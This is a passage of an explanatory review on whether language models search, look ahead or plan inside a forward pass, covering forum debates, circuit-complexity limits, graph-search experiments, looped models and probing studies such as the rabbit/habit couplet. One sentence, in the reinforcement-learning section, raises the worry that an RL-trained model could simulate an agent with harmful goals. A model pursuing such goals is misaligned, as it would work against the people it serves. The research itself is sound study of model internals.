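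The reply about pushing the problem back is right that you can't tell from a readable draft how the model arrived at it. The objection about waste is still a reason to doubt that every layer runs its own search, but a search could run in a few layers and add its result only once. The lookup-table picture fits the smooth improvement of the drafts, but it was a guess about the mechanism that the logit lens can't confirm.

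### Whether prediction rewards searching over continuations

In 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3, a forum post argued that searching over continuations internally would help a model predict the next token. Its main example was a poem about cheeses. After two rhyming lines on mozzarella, the third line begins "Cheddar is". The obvious next word is *orange*, which is hard to rhyme. The full poem uses *marigold* instead and rhymes it with *old* at the end of the next line.

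The post describes a hypothetical system that adds beam search to an ordinary language model. The combined system would extend the poem in many ways, take the first word of each successful continuation, and average the results with the model's original distribution. Since there are many ways to continue after *marigold* and few after *orange*, the system would give *marigold* a higher probability than the model alone would. When training raises the probability of *marigold*, it therefore moves the model toward the combined system's prediction. Over time, training might build something like beam search into the network.

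The post also argued that beam search would suit a transformer better than most search algorithms because it needs fewer sequential steps. Attention already finds information that scores highly by some criterion and passes it on for further processing. The worry was that a model might later use such a search for other tasks. For example, if chess problems in the training data rewarded looking for winning lines, the model might start planning in other areas too.

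However, training a model to predict better doesn't determine how it does so. The post acknowledged that learning which words are easy to rhyme might be easier for a model than looking ahead. Both methods would raise the probability of *marigold*, so the argument shows that look-ahead can be useful, but not that a model will learn it.

One objection was that a perfect next-token predictor couldn't gain anything from beam search. The correct probability of *marigold* already accounts for every way the poem might continue after it, so examining those continuations would add no information. The post's author agreed, but replied that training works on imperfect predictors, which might still improve by looking ahead. That reply is sound, because a model could compute the correct distribution in different ways, and the objection doesn't establish which one training will find.

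A more practical objection was that look-ahead would bring small gains for the large number of parameters it needed. Even an excellent weather forecaster does little better than chance many steps ahead, and text is similarly hard to predict because people write to tell readers things they couldn't have guessed. The objection applies most strongly to long, specific continuations. A model may be unable to predict how a story will end but still predict that the next noun probably starts with a vowel.

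Another participant thought that models look ahead all the time in a looser way. Partway through a sentence, a model might represent that it is in the middle of a common phrase, or that the sentence is about to become a question. This representation covers many possible continuations without spelling out any of them. The post's author called this a learned heuristic and considered it less worrying than a search that could be used for other purposes. Under the four-level standard, it could qualify as look-ahead, but it would qualify as search only if the model also weighed alternatives.

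### A model with continuations built in

The 2020 post suggested building a model with added look-ahead and checking whether it predicted real text better. Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) ran a small-scale experiment of this kind in *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*. For each prediction, an ordinary transformer generated five possible continuations of five tokens each. Extra layers, trained with log loss, then processed the text so far together with all five continuations and produced the next-token distribution.

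One task used logic puzzles in which each candidate answer was a string of 15 zeros and ones. Each puzzle had 64 conditions, and strings that broke fewer conditions were more probable. Because there were only 32,768 possible strings, the researchers could calculate the correct next-token probabilities exactly. They gave each model the first five digits and averaged the results over 50 puzzles.

| Model | Loss per token | Accuracy |
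|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary layers | 0.489 | 87.5% |
| 4 ordinary layers | 0.486 | 87.8% |
| 5 ordinary layers | 0.476 | 88.6% |
| 3 ordinary layers and 1 look-ahead layer | 0.476 | 88.9% |

One look-ahead layer helped about as much as two ordinary ones. The pattern was similar when models had to fill in missing letters, for example turning "d-s--e-a-c-" into "discrepancy", and when they had to form the correct endings of words in 52 languages.

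Du and colleagues then replaced the continuations with almost random strings. If the models were using the content of the continuations, their accuracy should have fallen a lot. It fell quickly for word endings, but only slightly for the logic puzzles and missing letters. Du and colleagues concluded that the models for the puzzles and missing letters were probably using the extra strings mainly to do more computation.

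The experiment shows that log loss can reward a model for using continuations when they are supplied. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary transformer would learn to generate them internally, since outside code generated them here and slowed the system 60-fold. The extra layers could also use the continuations in any way, and the system had no separate component trained to score them. Even when their content mattered, the model may have blended information from all five without choosing among them.

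A model that predicts someone who plans can either plan at the time (direct optimisation) or store the results that planning would have given (amortised optimisation). Du and colleagues note that for some artificial puzzles, computing the correct next-token probabilities is so hard that any general method needs an enormous amount of time or storage, under standard assumptions in computer science. Checking a finished solution to such a puzzle is easy, but predicting the next digit of a solution requires knowing which solutions remain possible. Ordinary text is unlikely to be this hard to predict on average, so a large network may be able to store good enough approximations.

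### Predicting a planner without planning

Some people describe language models as simulators, meaning that they continue a text by imitating whatever kind of author or process produced it. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts this with a person who has to predict the contents of an old manuscript and might call a librarian in Oxford. GPT might be able to explain how to make such a call, but it wouldn't consider making one to improve its prediction.

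Sceptics who commented on *Inner Misalignment in “Simulator” LLMs* argued that a model can imitate a planner without itself planning. In their view, "simulator" describes only a model's outward behaviour. A model can produce text like a chess player's commentary without containing a small chess player or a search over possible players. One of them also thought a program that only predicts text would almost have to be simpler than one that simulates a clever schemer who predicts text as part of a plan.

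These replies make a model's behaviour weaker evidence of internal search, but they don't show that its internals are simple. If a text depends on difficult planning, a model that predicts it well must somehow obtain the results of that planning.

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, the forum users habryka and dxu disagreed about whether a model could search within a single forward pass. habryka could imagine search across a full written answer, because each new token becomes input for the next pass, but found it hard to imagine within one pass. dxu pointed to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its network outputs only a distribution over the next move and an estimate of how the game will end. But it learned that distribution by imitating the results of a tree search of 800 positions, so dxu expected its internal computation to include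 some look-ahead.

AlphaZero shows that a next-move distribution can contain the results of a search over future moves, even though it doesn't list those moves. But a network trained to match those results could do so using stored patterns, an internal search or both, and the training target alone doesn't determine which.

habryka made a further distinction between "1-token" and "n-token" reasoners. An n-token reasoner would choose each token partly for its effect on later ones. For example, it might write out a useful fact now because that would make the rest of a proof easier. habryka argued that pretraining doesn't teach this, because the model always receives the true earlier text, whatever it predicted.

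In the accountant example, the noun after *a* is always *bookkeeper*, so predicting it adds no loss. After *an*, the model still has to divide its probability between *accountant* and *auditor*, and the loss averages 0.41 nats. Pretraining gives the model no incentive to favour *a* just because the next noun would be easier to predict. Lowering the probability of *an* from 0.7 to 0.2 adds 0.58 nats to the loss for the article and doesn't reduce the loss for the noun, because the noun's context comes from the training text.

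A commenter objected that sampling from each next-token distribution is equivalent to sampling from the model's distribution over whole texts, since the probabilities multiply:

p(an accountant) = p(an) × p(accountant | an) = 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6

This is correct, and it means that a model can assign sensible probabilities to long texts one token at a time. habryka replied that the point was about what training encourages. Pretraining encourages a model to use likely future words to predict the present one, but not to steer toward a future that is easier to predict. Training can still shape the activations at one position to help with later predictions, because later positions use them through attention. The loss leaves out only the effect of the model's own choice of token.

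dxu doubted that this put a firm limit on internal search. If the training text came from a superintelligence, a sufficiently large model would have to do something like search in a single pass to predict it well. habryka agreed with that conclusion, but thought that ordinary pretraining gives models much weaker practice at long chains of reasoning than people get. Neither of them claimed to be confident about what transformers actually learn.

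### How reinforcement learning changes the argument

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a person or program gives the answer a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The network still outputs a distribution at every step, but the distribution is now a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes each token as an action and the text so far as the state.

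This changes which distribution is best. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) is the reward for it, then training tries to maximise:

expected reward = Σ π(y) r(y)

Suppose a program gives one point for "an accountant" and nothing for any other answer. A model that keeps its pretrained probabilities writes "an accountant" 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 points on average. Moving probability to that answer raises the average, and the best policy gives *an* and then *accountant* a probability of 1. That policy's log loss on the original texts would be infinite. If the program accepted all three nouns, the model would gain no reward by preferring one of them.

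Developers often also penalise the model for moving too far from its original distribution. The strength of the penalty is a number, β, and the best probability for each answer is then proportional to:

original probability × e^(reward / β)

With β = 0.5, the probability of "an accountant" would rise from 0.6 to about 0.92, leaving about 0.08 for the alternatives.

Reinforcement learning also rewards tokens for what they lead to. A model could learn to write *an* because a rewarded noun can follow it, or to work out an intermediate result because doing so improves the final answer. habryka expected that even a small amount of such training could teach a model to repeat a long problem before the problem dropped out of the context window. During pretraining, the model would do this only when human writers did.

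The argument for distributions is therefore strongest for a model that has only been pretrained. Reinforcement learning can reward a forward pass that compares several continuations, picks the best and puts nearly all its probability on that continuation's first token. *janus simulators* describes a related view, that pure GPT is not a concern but GPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback might be, because it could successfully simulate an agent with harmful goals.

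habryka considered the amount of reinforcement learning tiny compared with pretraining, but the dialogue dates from the time of GPT-4. Developers have since made it a much larger part of training for models that write out their reasoning. That strengthens the incentive to choose good continuations, though it doesn't determine where the choosing happens. A model can earn the same reward with a learned rule, an internal search or a comparison written into its chain of thought, and the written comparison has far more computation available than any single forward pass.

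## How much search fits in one forward pass

Any search inside a forward pass has to finish by the last layer. Dupuis and janus argue in *Searching for Search* that the arrangement of a transformer's layers makes some kinds of search impossible and others hard to learn.

### Serial steps and separate weights

Some steps of a search depend on the results of others. A program exploring a maze can't examine the corridors beyond a junction until it has found the junction. In a transformer, the dependent step has to come later in the stack of layers. gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers of two parts each, so a chain of dependent steps can pass through at most 72 parts. If evaluating one candidate took four layers, the model could evaluate at most nine candidates one after another, with no layers left for anything else.

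A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because extra positions let the network do more computation in parallel without adding sequential steps. If layer 10 computes something about *dog*, layer 11 can use the result at every later position, but layer 3 can't use it anywhere, because information only moves upward through the layers. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, pass a layer's result at one word back into the same layer at the next word, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the text. A transformer can send a result back to its first layer only by writing a token.

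Each layer also has its own weights. An ordinary program can define an evaluation routine once and call it a thousand times, but if a transformer needs the routine in layers 5 to 8 and again in layers 13 to 16, training has to produce it twice. Dupuis and janus expect this to discourage algorithms that reuse the same routine many times. It also weakens a common reason for expecting search, which is that a short program for exploring chess moves could replace a book of memorised openings. If the network needs a new copy of the program for every use, each copy adds to its length.

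A transformer layer applies the same weights at every position. If ten candidates each have their own token in the prompt, one copy of an evaluation routine could run on all ten at once. The architecture is therefore better suited to searching many candidates in parallel than to trying them in turn and using each result to choose the next.

### What fixed depth rules out

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes the limit on serial steps precise by comparing transformers with circuits. The circuits are made of threshold gates, which compare the number of 1s in their input with a fixed number. For example, a gate that checks for at most three 1s outputs 0 for 110011, which has four. The number of gates can grow with the length of the circuit's input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. But the longest path through the circuit must stay below a fixed limit,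 however long the input gets.

TC⁰ is the set of problems that such circuits can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve anything outside TC⁰ in one pass. Their proof assumes that the network's numbers have limited precision, but *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model could use.

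If some widely believed conjectures are true, several problems that people usually solve by searching lie outside TC⁰. One is satisfiability, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Another is general planning, which means finding actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. Solving simultaneous equations is also outside TC⁰ under these conjectures, though it doesn't require a search.

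According to the theorem, no fixed-depth transformer can solve all cases of satisfiability exactly in one pass. This limit holds whether the model searches or applies heuristics, so it can't show whether a particular model searches. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their negative results apply only to large enough inputs, so a transformer might solve small cases easily. The results also don't cover a model that uses its own earlier output as input.

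Some searches also fit within TC⁰. To find the largest number in a list, a circuit can compare every pair at once and pick a number that is no smaller than any other. This takes the same few steps for 10 numbers as for 10,000, although the longer list needs many more gates.

Later work shows how much a little extra depth would help. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied graph connectivity. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with links between some of them, called edges. The task is to decide whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. Under the usual conjectures, no fixed-depth transformer can do this for graphs of every size, but a transformer can do it if its depth grows slowly with the number of vertices:

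layers = 18 + 2 × log₂(number of vertices)

The construction doubles the maximum path length it covers in each round. The network starts with the direct links. If one link leads from *i* to *k* and another from *k* to *j*, it can record that *j* is within two steps of *i*. The next round finds paths of up to four steps, then eight, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 128 vertices, so 32 layers are enough, and 80 layers would be enough for about 2.1 billion vertices.

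The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph with n vertices, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 vertices and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion. Some of its attention heads use later positions, which ordinary language models can't do. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. A much faster method seems unlikely. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that, for graphs with few edges, known parallel methods with similar memory limits all seem to need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the graph's size.

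Merrill and Sabharwal did train models on a different serial task, tracking five objects through a long sequence of shuffles. About five extra layers doubled the number of shuffles a model could follow with at least 95% accuracy, while making a six-layer model twice as wide added only about seven shuffles. A search that had to follow a long chain of consequences would face the same limit, although tracking shuffles isn't itself a search, because there is nothing to choose between.

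### Constant time per token

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argues that a system that takes constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning, because hard problems require more work than easy ones. Standard transformers do take roughly constant time per token. Attention takes longer as the text grows, but for two prompts of the same length, the model does as much work per token on a simple sum as on a difficult chess position.

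A forward pass does a fixed amount of computation, so it can't run a search that continues until it finds a solution. But a search can also stop after a fixed amount of work. A chess program that examines 800 positions before every move is still searching. A transformer could similarly evaluate a limited number of candidates in parallel in one forward pass. It would fail on problems that required more candidates, but a model that relied on heuristics might fail on them too, so failure on hard problems doesn't show which method a model uses.

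### Training a transformer to search graphs

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, tested whether transformers can learn to search through training. They gave small models a list of one-way edges, a start vertex and a goal vertex, and trained them to output the next vertex on a path to the goal. In one example, the edges lead from 4 to 1, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, 8 to 4 and 2 to 3. The start is 8 and the goal is 6, so the answer is 3. Going to 4 would lead to a dead end at 1.

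The same task can take the form of a proof. If Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded and has fur. Being warm-blooded means she can shiver, and having fur means she sheds. The next step in proving that Alice can shiver is "Alice is warm-blooded".

Difficulty depends on how far ahead a model has to look before it can tell the right branch from the others. Saparov and colleagues call this the lookahead, and in the example it is 2. They trained models on three kinds of graph:

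- **Naive:** random graphs, which rarely need a lookahead of more than 2.
- **Star:** several separate chains leading out from the start, with the goal at the end of one.
- **Balanced:** graphs with every lookahead from 1 to 20 in equal proportion, plus extra edges and vertices that make simple shortcuts useless.

The models had six layers, each with one attention head, and were trained on 883 million examples of graphs with up to 41 vertices. Unlike ordinary language models, they could attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The table gives their accuracy on new graphs. A fourth model was trained only on balanced graphs with lookaheads of up to 12.

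| Training graphs | Naive test graphs | Lookahead 2 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 15 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 100% | 26% | 40% | 52% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84% | 49% |

A 41-vertex graph with a lookahead of 20 has room for only two full branches, so 49% accuracy is no better than guessing. The model trained on naive graphs did almost perfectly on other graphs of that kind, so testing it only on those would have missed its failure at longer lookaheads.

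Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights in the models to see which ones affected the answer, then altered the input to see what information each important attention step used. From this they reconstructed the computation for 2,000 graphs per model, which showed that each vertex's vector held information about the set of other vertices reachable from it. At each layer, attention copied in the set from a vertex at the edge of the existing set, and the network merged the two. If each merge doubles how far the set reaches, this is the method Merrill and Sabharwal used in their proof.

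In the model trained on balanced graphs, this algorithm accounted for 92% to 99% of examples, depending on the type of graph. The same analysis of an untrained model found it in at most 5% of examples. Saparov and colleagues caution that the trained models may also use other methods on some examples.

The merges also help explain why the fourth model failed on long lookaheads. With perfect doubling, six layers could cover paths of 32 steps. But between 20% and 35% of this model's merges didn't use the largest sets available. Training didn't require it to use them, because no lookahead in training exceeded 12.

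### A small graph, layer by layer

Suppose the start leads to both A and D. From A, the path continues through B and C to the goal. From D, it continues through E and F to a dead end at H. The model has to choose between A and D. The table lists the vertices that each vertex is known to reach in an idealised version of the algorithm.

| Vertex | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
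| A | B | B, C | B, C, goal |
| B | C | C, goal | C, goal |
| C | goal | goal | goal |
| D | E | E, F | E, F, H |
| E | F | F, H | F, H |
| F | H | H | H |

Layer 1 uses only the edges in the prompt. In layer 2, A merges B's set into its own and gains C. In layer 3, A merges in C's set and gains the goal, while D merges in F's set and gains only H. A later layer can then choose A, the neighbour of the start whose set contains the goal.

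This version meets the third of the standard's four levels. A and D are both candidates, the network evaluates each by checking whether it leads to the goal, and the result determines the output. It also partly meets the fourth, because the goal is part of the input and the same procedure works for any goal in the graph. Most of the computation doesn't depend on the goal, since the reachable sets would be the same if the goal were H.

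The evidence for the trained models is slightly weaker. Saparov and colleagues counted an example as explained if they could trace merges from every vertex on the correct path to the output, which doesn't require the model to have evaluated D. The algorithm can also run backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead to it. The goal's set would then contain A, and the model could look for a neighbour of the start in that set without scoring D separately. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a general method for finding paths in one pass, and that it probably compares branches. To confirm the comparison, researchers could edit D's stored set to include the goal and check whether the model becomes more likely to choose D.

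### Larger graphs, larger models and written steps

Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each maximum graph size, up to about 50 vertices. The share of models that learned the task fell as the graphs grew, almost to zero at the largest sizes. Eight layers of perfect doubling could cover paths of 128 steps, so depth wasn't the obstacle. The difficulty seems to be getting training to find the algorithm.

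Larger models didn't solve this problem. Saparov and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters on graphs of up to 31 vertices. The larger ones improved faster at first, but size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the full solution. Models that could attend only to earlier positions, like ordinary language models, had the same trouble, and so did models that received the graphs as sentences.

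They took this as a sign that scale alone won't produce robust search, though they allowed that much larger models might behave differently. That qualification matters because many language models have over a thousand times as many parameters as the largest one they tested. The tested models were also trained only on graph problems, so the results are weak evidence about what a large model might learn from varied text and later reinforcement learning.

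Writing out the search made it easier to learn. In one version, the models learned depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then backtracks to the last unexplored option. Each input listed the vertices visited so far, and the model predicted the next one. Three layers were enough for every graph size tested, since the model no longer had to find the whole path in one pass. But large graphs remained hard and took more training. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

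Part of the difficulty was backtracking over long distances. A seven-layer model got only 15% of cases right when it had to backtrack 15 places, but 87% after training with random blanks between the visited vertices. The blanks did not help with larger graphs.

In another version, the models first chose a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbour and then named that neighbour. Large graphs were difficult here too, and scale again didn't help. Written steps therefore remove the limit on serial depth, but the model still has to learn to choose each step correctly.

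### Gradient descent within a pass

A forward pass might also optimise by improving a single candidate. Von Oswald and colleagues claim that some transformers do this by running gradient descent on an internal objective. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* examines a 2022 version of the claim, which was about small models that learn a numerical rule from examples in the prompt.

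Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the number that goes with 3. A program could fit the rule y = wx by starting with w = 0 and repeatedly changing w to reduce the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives:

new w = 0 + 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1

The prediction for 3 is now 3. Two more steps raise w to 1.5 and then 1.75, on the way to the correct value of 2.

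A simplified attention layer, without softmax, can make the same first prediction. It multiplies the query, 3, by each earlier x to get a weight for the matching y, then adds up the results:

prediction = 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3

Von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer models of this kind and found that the models matched one step of gradient descent, both in their predictions and in how those predictions changed with the input. Since each layer can do one step, a stack of layers could in principle do several.

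The match was less clear in more realistic models. Models with several layers didn't match ordinary gradient descent, so von Oswald and colleagues had to introduce a variant with an extra adjustable number. With softmax attention, which real language models use, the match was close at best. The post's author praised the one-layer result but found it unsurprising, because one step of gradient descent on a linear rule is a linear calculation, and so is the attention in the one-layer model. The author also pointed out that the models were trained specifically on these number problems. When someone gives GPT the capitals of France and Spain and then asks for Germany's, the model has already learned the answer in training and mainly has to identify the kind of question, so it isn't clear what error gradient descent would be reducing.

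The post also criticises a 2022 paper by Dai and colleagues, which compared learning from examples in a prompt with training a GPT model on the same examples. The resulting changes inside the model were more similar than chance would predict, but any two changes that improve the answers might be similar, whatever caused them. The post doesn't address the version of the claim that von Oswald and colleagues published in September 2023, so some of its criticisms may not apply to that version.

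Even if the claim is right, the process is a borderline case of search. It evaluates w = 0, uses the error to produce the next candidate, w = 1, evaluates that, and continues, but it never compares two candidates and picks the better one. It is closer to the third level than the successive drafts visible through the logit lens are, because the examples in the prompt include the right answers, which allow it to measure its error. But the attention layer computes only a weighted sum, which can be described without mentioning an objective, so matching the output of gradient descent doesn't show that the network represents an objective.

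Comments under the post discuss a related problem with the drafts. One commenter cited the tuned lens as evidence that language models update a prediction from layer to layer. The author replied that predictions read from the layers of almost any network would improve in this way. An image classifier detects lines, then curves, then eyes and faces, and the image's label is easier to guess from faces than from lines. A single lens that worked at every layer would be better evidence, since it would suggest that the layers were all updating the same prediction. A lens made for one layer does work fairly well at others, but less well the further apart the layers are.

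### Looped models

Some newer models, called looped transformers, relax the limits on depth by running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Each loop adds serial steps, and a routine the network has learned once is available in every loop. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) states the gain in terms of circuit depth. If one run of the block needs a circuit of depth d, r loops need a depth of at most r × d.

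*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) compares ways of adding computation. Blank tokens give a transformer more room for parallel work but keep it within TC⁰. Loops can take it further if their number grows with the length of the input, and even slow growth is enough, with blank tokens, to cover the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Under standard conjectures, chain of thought is more powerful still, but it is slower because the model must write tokens one at a time.

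Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, looked for search in Huginn-0125, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers at the start, a block of four that repeats, and two at the end, so with 30 loops an input passes through the equivalent of 124 layers. Because training varied the number of loops, the final layers can turn the vector after any loop into a next-token distribution. Each distribution is what the model would output if it stopped there, which avoids a weakness of the logit lens.

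Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four answer choices each and averaged the results over 25 orderings of the choices. One question asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model's probabilities began roughly even, then favoured *fish*, and finally switched to *echinoderm*, the correct answer. They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops and a different answer later led for at least three and was still ahead at the end. This happened in 32% of cases with plausible wrong answers.

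Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34% higher in cases with backtracking. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. They compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but a third would be a fairer baseline because their breakdown covers only the three wrong answers. The figure is far above either baseline. The new answer was correct in 52% of reversals and another wrong answer in the rest.

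The model also took longer to settle when the wrong answers were plausible. According to the paper's main text, it took 54% more loops than when they were obviously wrong. That would make exploration about 35% shorter with obviously wrong answers, whereas the abstract says 54% shorter. When none of the four answers was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 loops.

Cui and Ye describe this as search, but the leading answer can change without search. A quick association between *starfish* and *fish* could raise one answer in the early loops, and slower recall of biological facts could raise another later. The lead would then change through addition alone, as it could in the toy forward pass. The higher accuracy doesn't prove that reversing helped, because the questions with reversals may differ from the rest in other ways. The model does keep probability on several answers,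 which hints at the second level, but Cui and Ye didn't alter its activations to test whether it evaluates them. Their evidence also comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions, where the prompt supplies all the candidates.

Loops make it easier to test for search because researchers can vary how long a model computes before it answers, as they have with networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

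### Training a model to look ahead

*Thinking into the Future* describes another way to add serial steps, called latent lookahead. Before writing a token, the model takes its final vector and feeds it back in as an extra position, without turning it into text. It repeats this several times. The first extra position is trained to predict the next token, the second the one after that, and so on. The extra positions can all attend to one another, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction for the next one.

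Sudoku shows why this could help. In a 4×4 puzzle, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1. A model that fills in the cells from left to right has to account for the later cell before it writes anything.

The experiments used two-layer transformers trained from scratch on each task. In ProsQA, the model must identify which of two vertices can be reached from a starting vertex. In the maze task, it must output the path through a maze. One comparison model received blank tokens before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no training to predict further ahead.

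| Method | 4×4 Sudoku | 9×9 Sudoku | ProsQA | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent lookahead | 93.5% | 35.5% | 91.8% | 21.5% |
| Blank tokens | 86.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 19.5% |
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 18.5% |

Extra layers alone didn't match these gains. An ordinary 32-layer model solved 80% of the 4×4 puzzles, while a two-layer model with 15 rounds of latent lookahead solved 89% using similar computation. Performance fell when the researchers prevented the earlier extra positions from attending to the later ones, so some of the benefit came from using later predictions to revise earlier ones.

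This is good evidence of look-ahead, but the training directly rewarded the model for predicting later tokens, so it doesn't show that ordinary next-token training would produce the same ability. Adding the method to existing language models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters gave mixed results on mathematics and logic, and the models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead.

At the extra positions, the model sometimes divided its probability between several digits, and its prediction for the first cell sharpened over successive rounds. This could be a search, in which the model considers 1 and 3 and rejects the one that leads to a contradiction. It could also be elimination, in which a 3 elsewhere in the row lowers the probability of a 3 in this cell. Dupuis and janus suggested that transformers might combine the two, using early guesses at a solution to identify constraints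 and using the constraints to improve the guesses. We can't tell from the probabilities alone which of these is happening, because in each case the model would start out undecided between 1 and 3 and end up confident in 1.

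## What has been found inside models: looking ahead and comparing alternatives

Researchers who have a model's weights can change its activations partway through a forward pass and see what happens to the output. Such experiments have shown that some language models look ahead, at least over short distances. There is much less evidence that they compare alternatives.

### Decodable information and used information

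A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as a word the model will write several tokens later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that word, but the model may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, yet producing them takes no planning.

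A vector can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright". Attention at the line break might copy the word's sound into the vector there, and a probe could use the copy to guess that the second line will end in "night". But if later positions get the sound directly from "fright", the copy has no effect on what the model writes. *Where's the Plan?* offers this as one possible explanation for its own successful probes.

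Researchers can distinguish these cases with an intervention. They change some activations, let the forward pass continue, and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have written. They can set part of a vector to zero (ablation), push it in a chosen direction (steering), or replace it with the vector from a different prompt (activation patching). If replacing the vector at the line break makes the model rhyme with the other prompt's first line, the model was using the rhyme information there.

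Probing activations and replacing them can lead to very different conclusions. Hanna and Ameisen gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original animal still appeared most of the time.

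One of the stories continued with "a small, curious fox", but "a small, curious" could have introduced many other animals. The probe may have detected clues that made a fox likely before the model had chosen one. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the choice might also depend on activations at other positions, which the patch did not change.

Interventions can also mislead, because a strong enough one will damage any model. In one programming task in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, the researchers suppressed features for a minus sign that the model was going to write later. The minus sign disappeared, but the rest of the program also turned into nonsense with stray quotation marks. They classed such cases as "can't say".

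### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some of the early evidence came from chess. In *Evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They detected representations of the best moves up to three ply ahead, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. A ply is one player's move, so three ply can include the network's move, the reply and the network's next move. Later work on a network that plays Sokoban found vectors that encode a sequence of box moves.

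This is what dxu expected of AlphaZero's network. *Where's the Plan?* cites the chess study as mechanistic evidence of learned look-ahead, which puts the study at the first level of the standard. The probes looked for the best moves, though, so they can't show whether the network also represented worse moves and rejected them. Looking ahead also helps far more directly in chess than in predicting ordinary text, so the result may not hold for language models.

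### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known example in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They looked for features, which are patterns of activation that they can match to a concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

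When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. Hanna and Ameisen point out that this changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. "Starving" suits a rabbit, while "powerful" suits a habit. The model was therefore using a later word to choose earlier ones, which is the first level. It also had two options available before it started the line, which is the second level.

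But the experiment doesn't establish the third level. The word "carrot" might activate "rabbit" more strongly than anything in the line activates "habit". The stronger feature would then determine the line, and if it were removed, the weaker one would determine it instead. In the toy forward pass, *cat* beat *dog* in the same way, through addition. The switch to "habit" shows that the second candidate can replace the first, but the model may have chosen "rabbit" without comparing the two.

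### One word ahead: *a*, *an*, *is* and *are*

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning, much as *What's the plan?* does. An early representation must cause the model to write a later word (forward planning) and also to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it processes "Texas", and ablating that representation might stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the forward condition. But the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital, so "Austin" has no influence on the word before it. Forward planning alone therefore doesn't reach the first level of the standard.

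The test of both conditions used prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article depends on the noun after it. It covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 required *a* and 105 required *an*. Every model chose *a* in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models never chose *an*. The 4-billion and 8-billion models did progressively better, but only the 14-billion model chose *an* in over 80% of the cases that required it.

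When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, the larger of the models that failed on *an* usually gave the expected noun, so an inability to produce the noun doesn't explain their failures. A related task used prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Small models could compute the answer but still produced sentences like "there are 1 dog".

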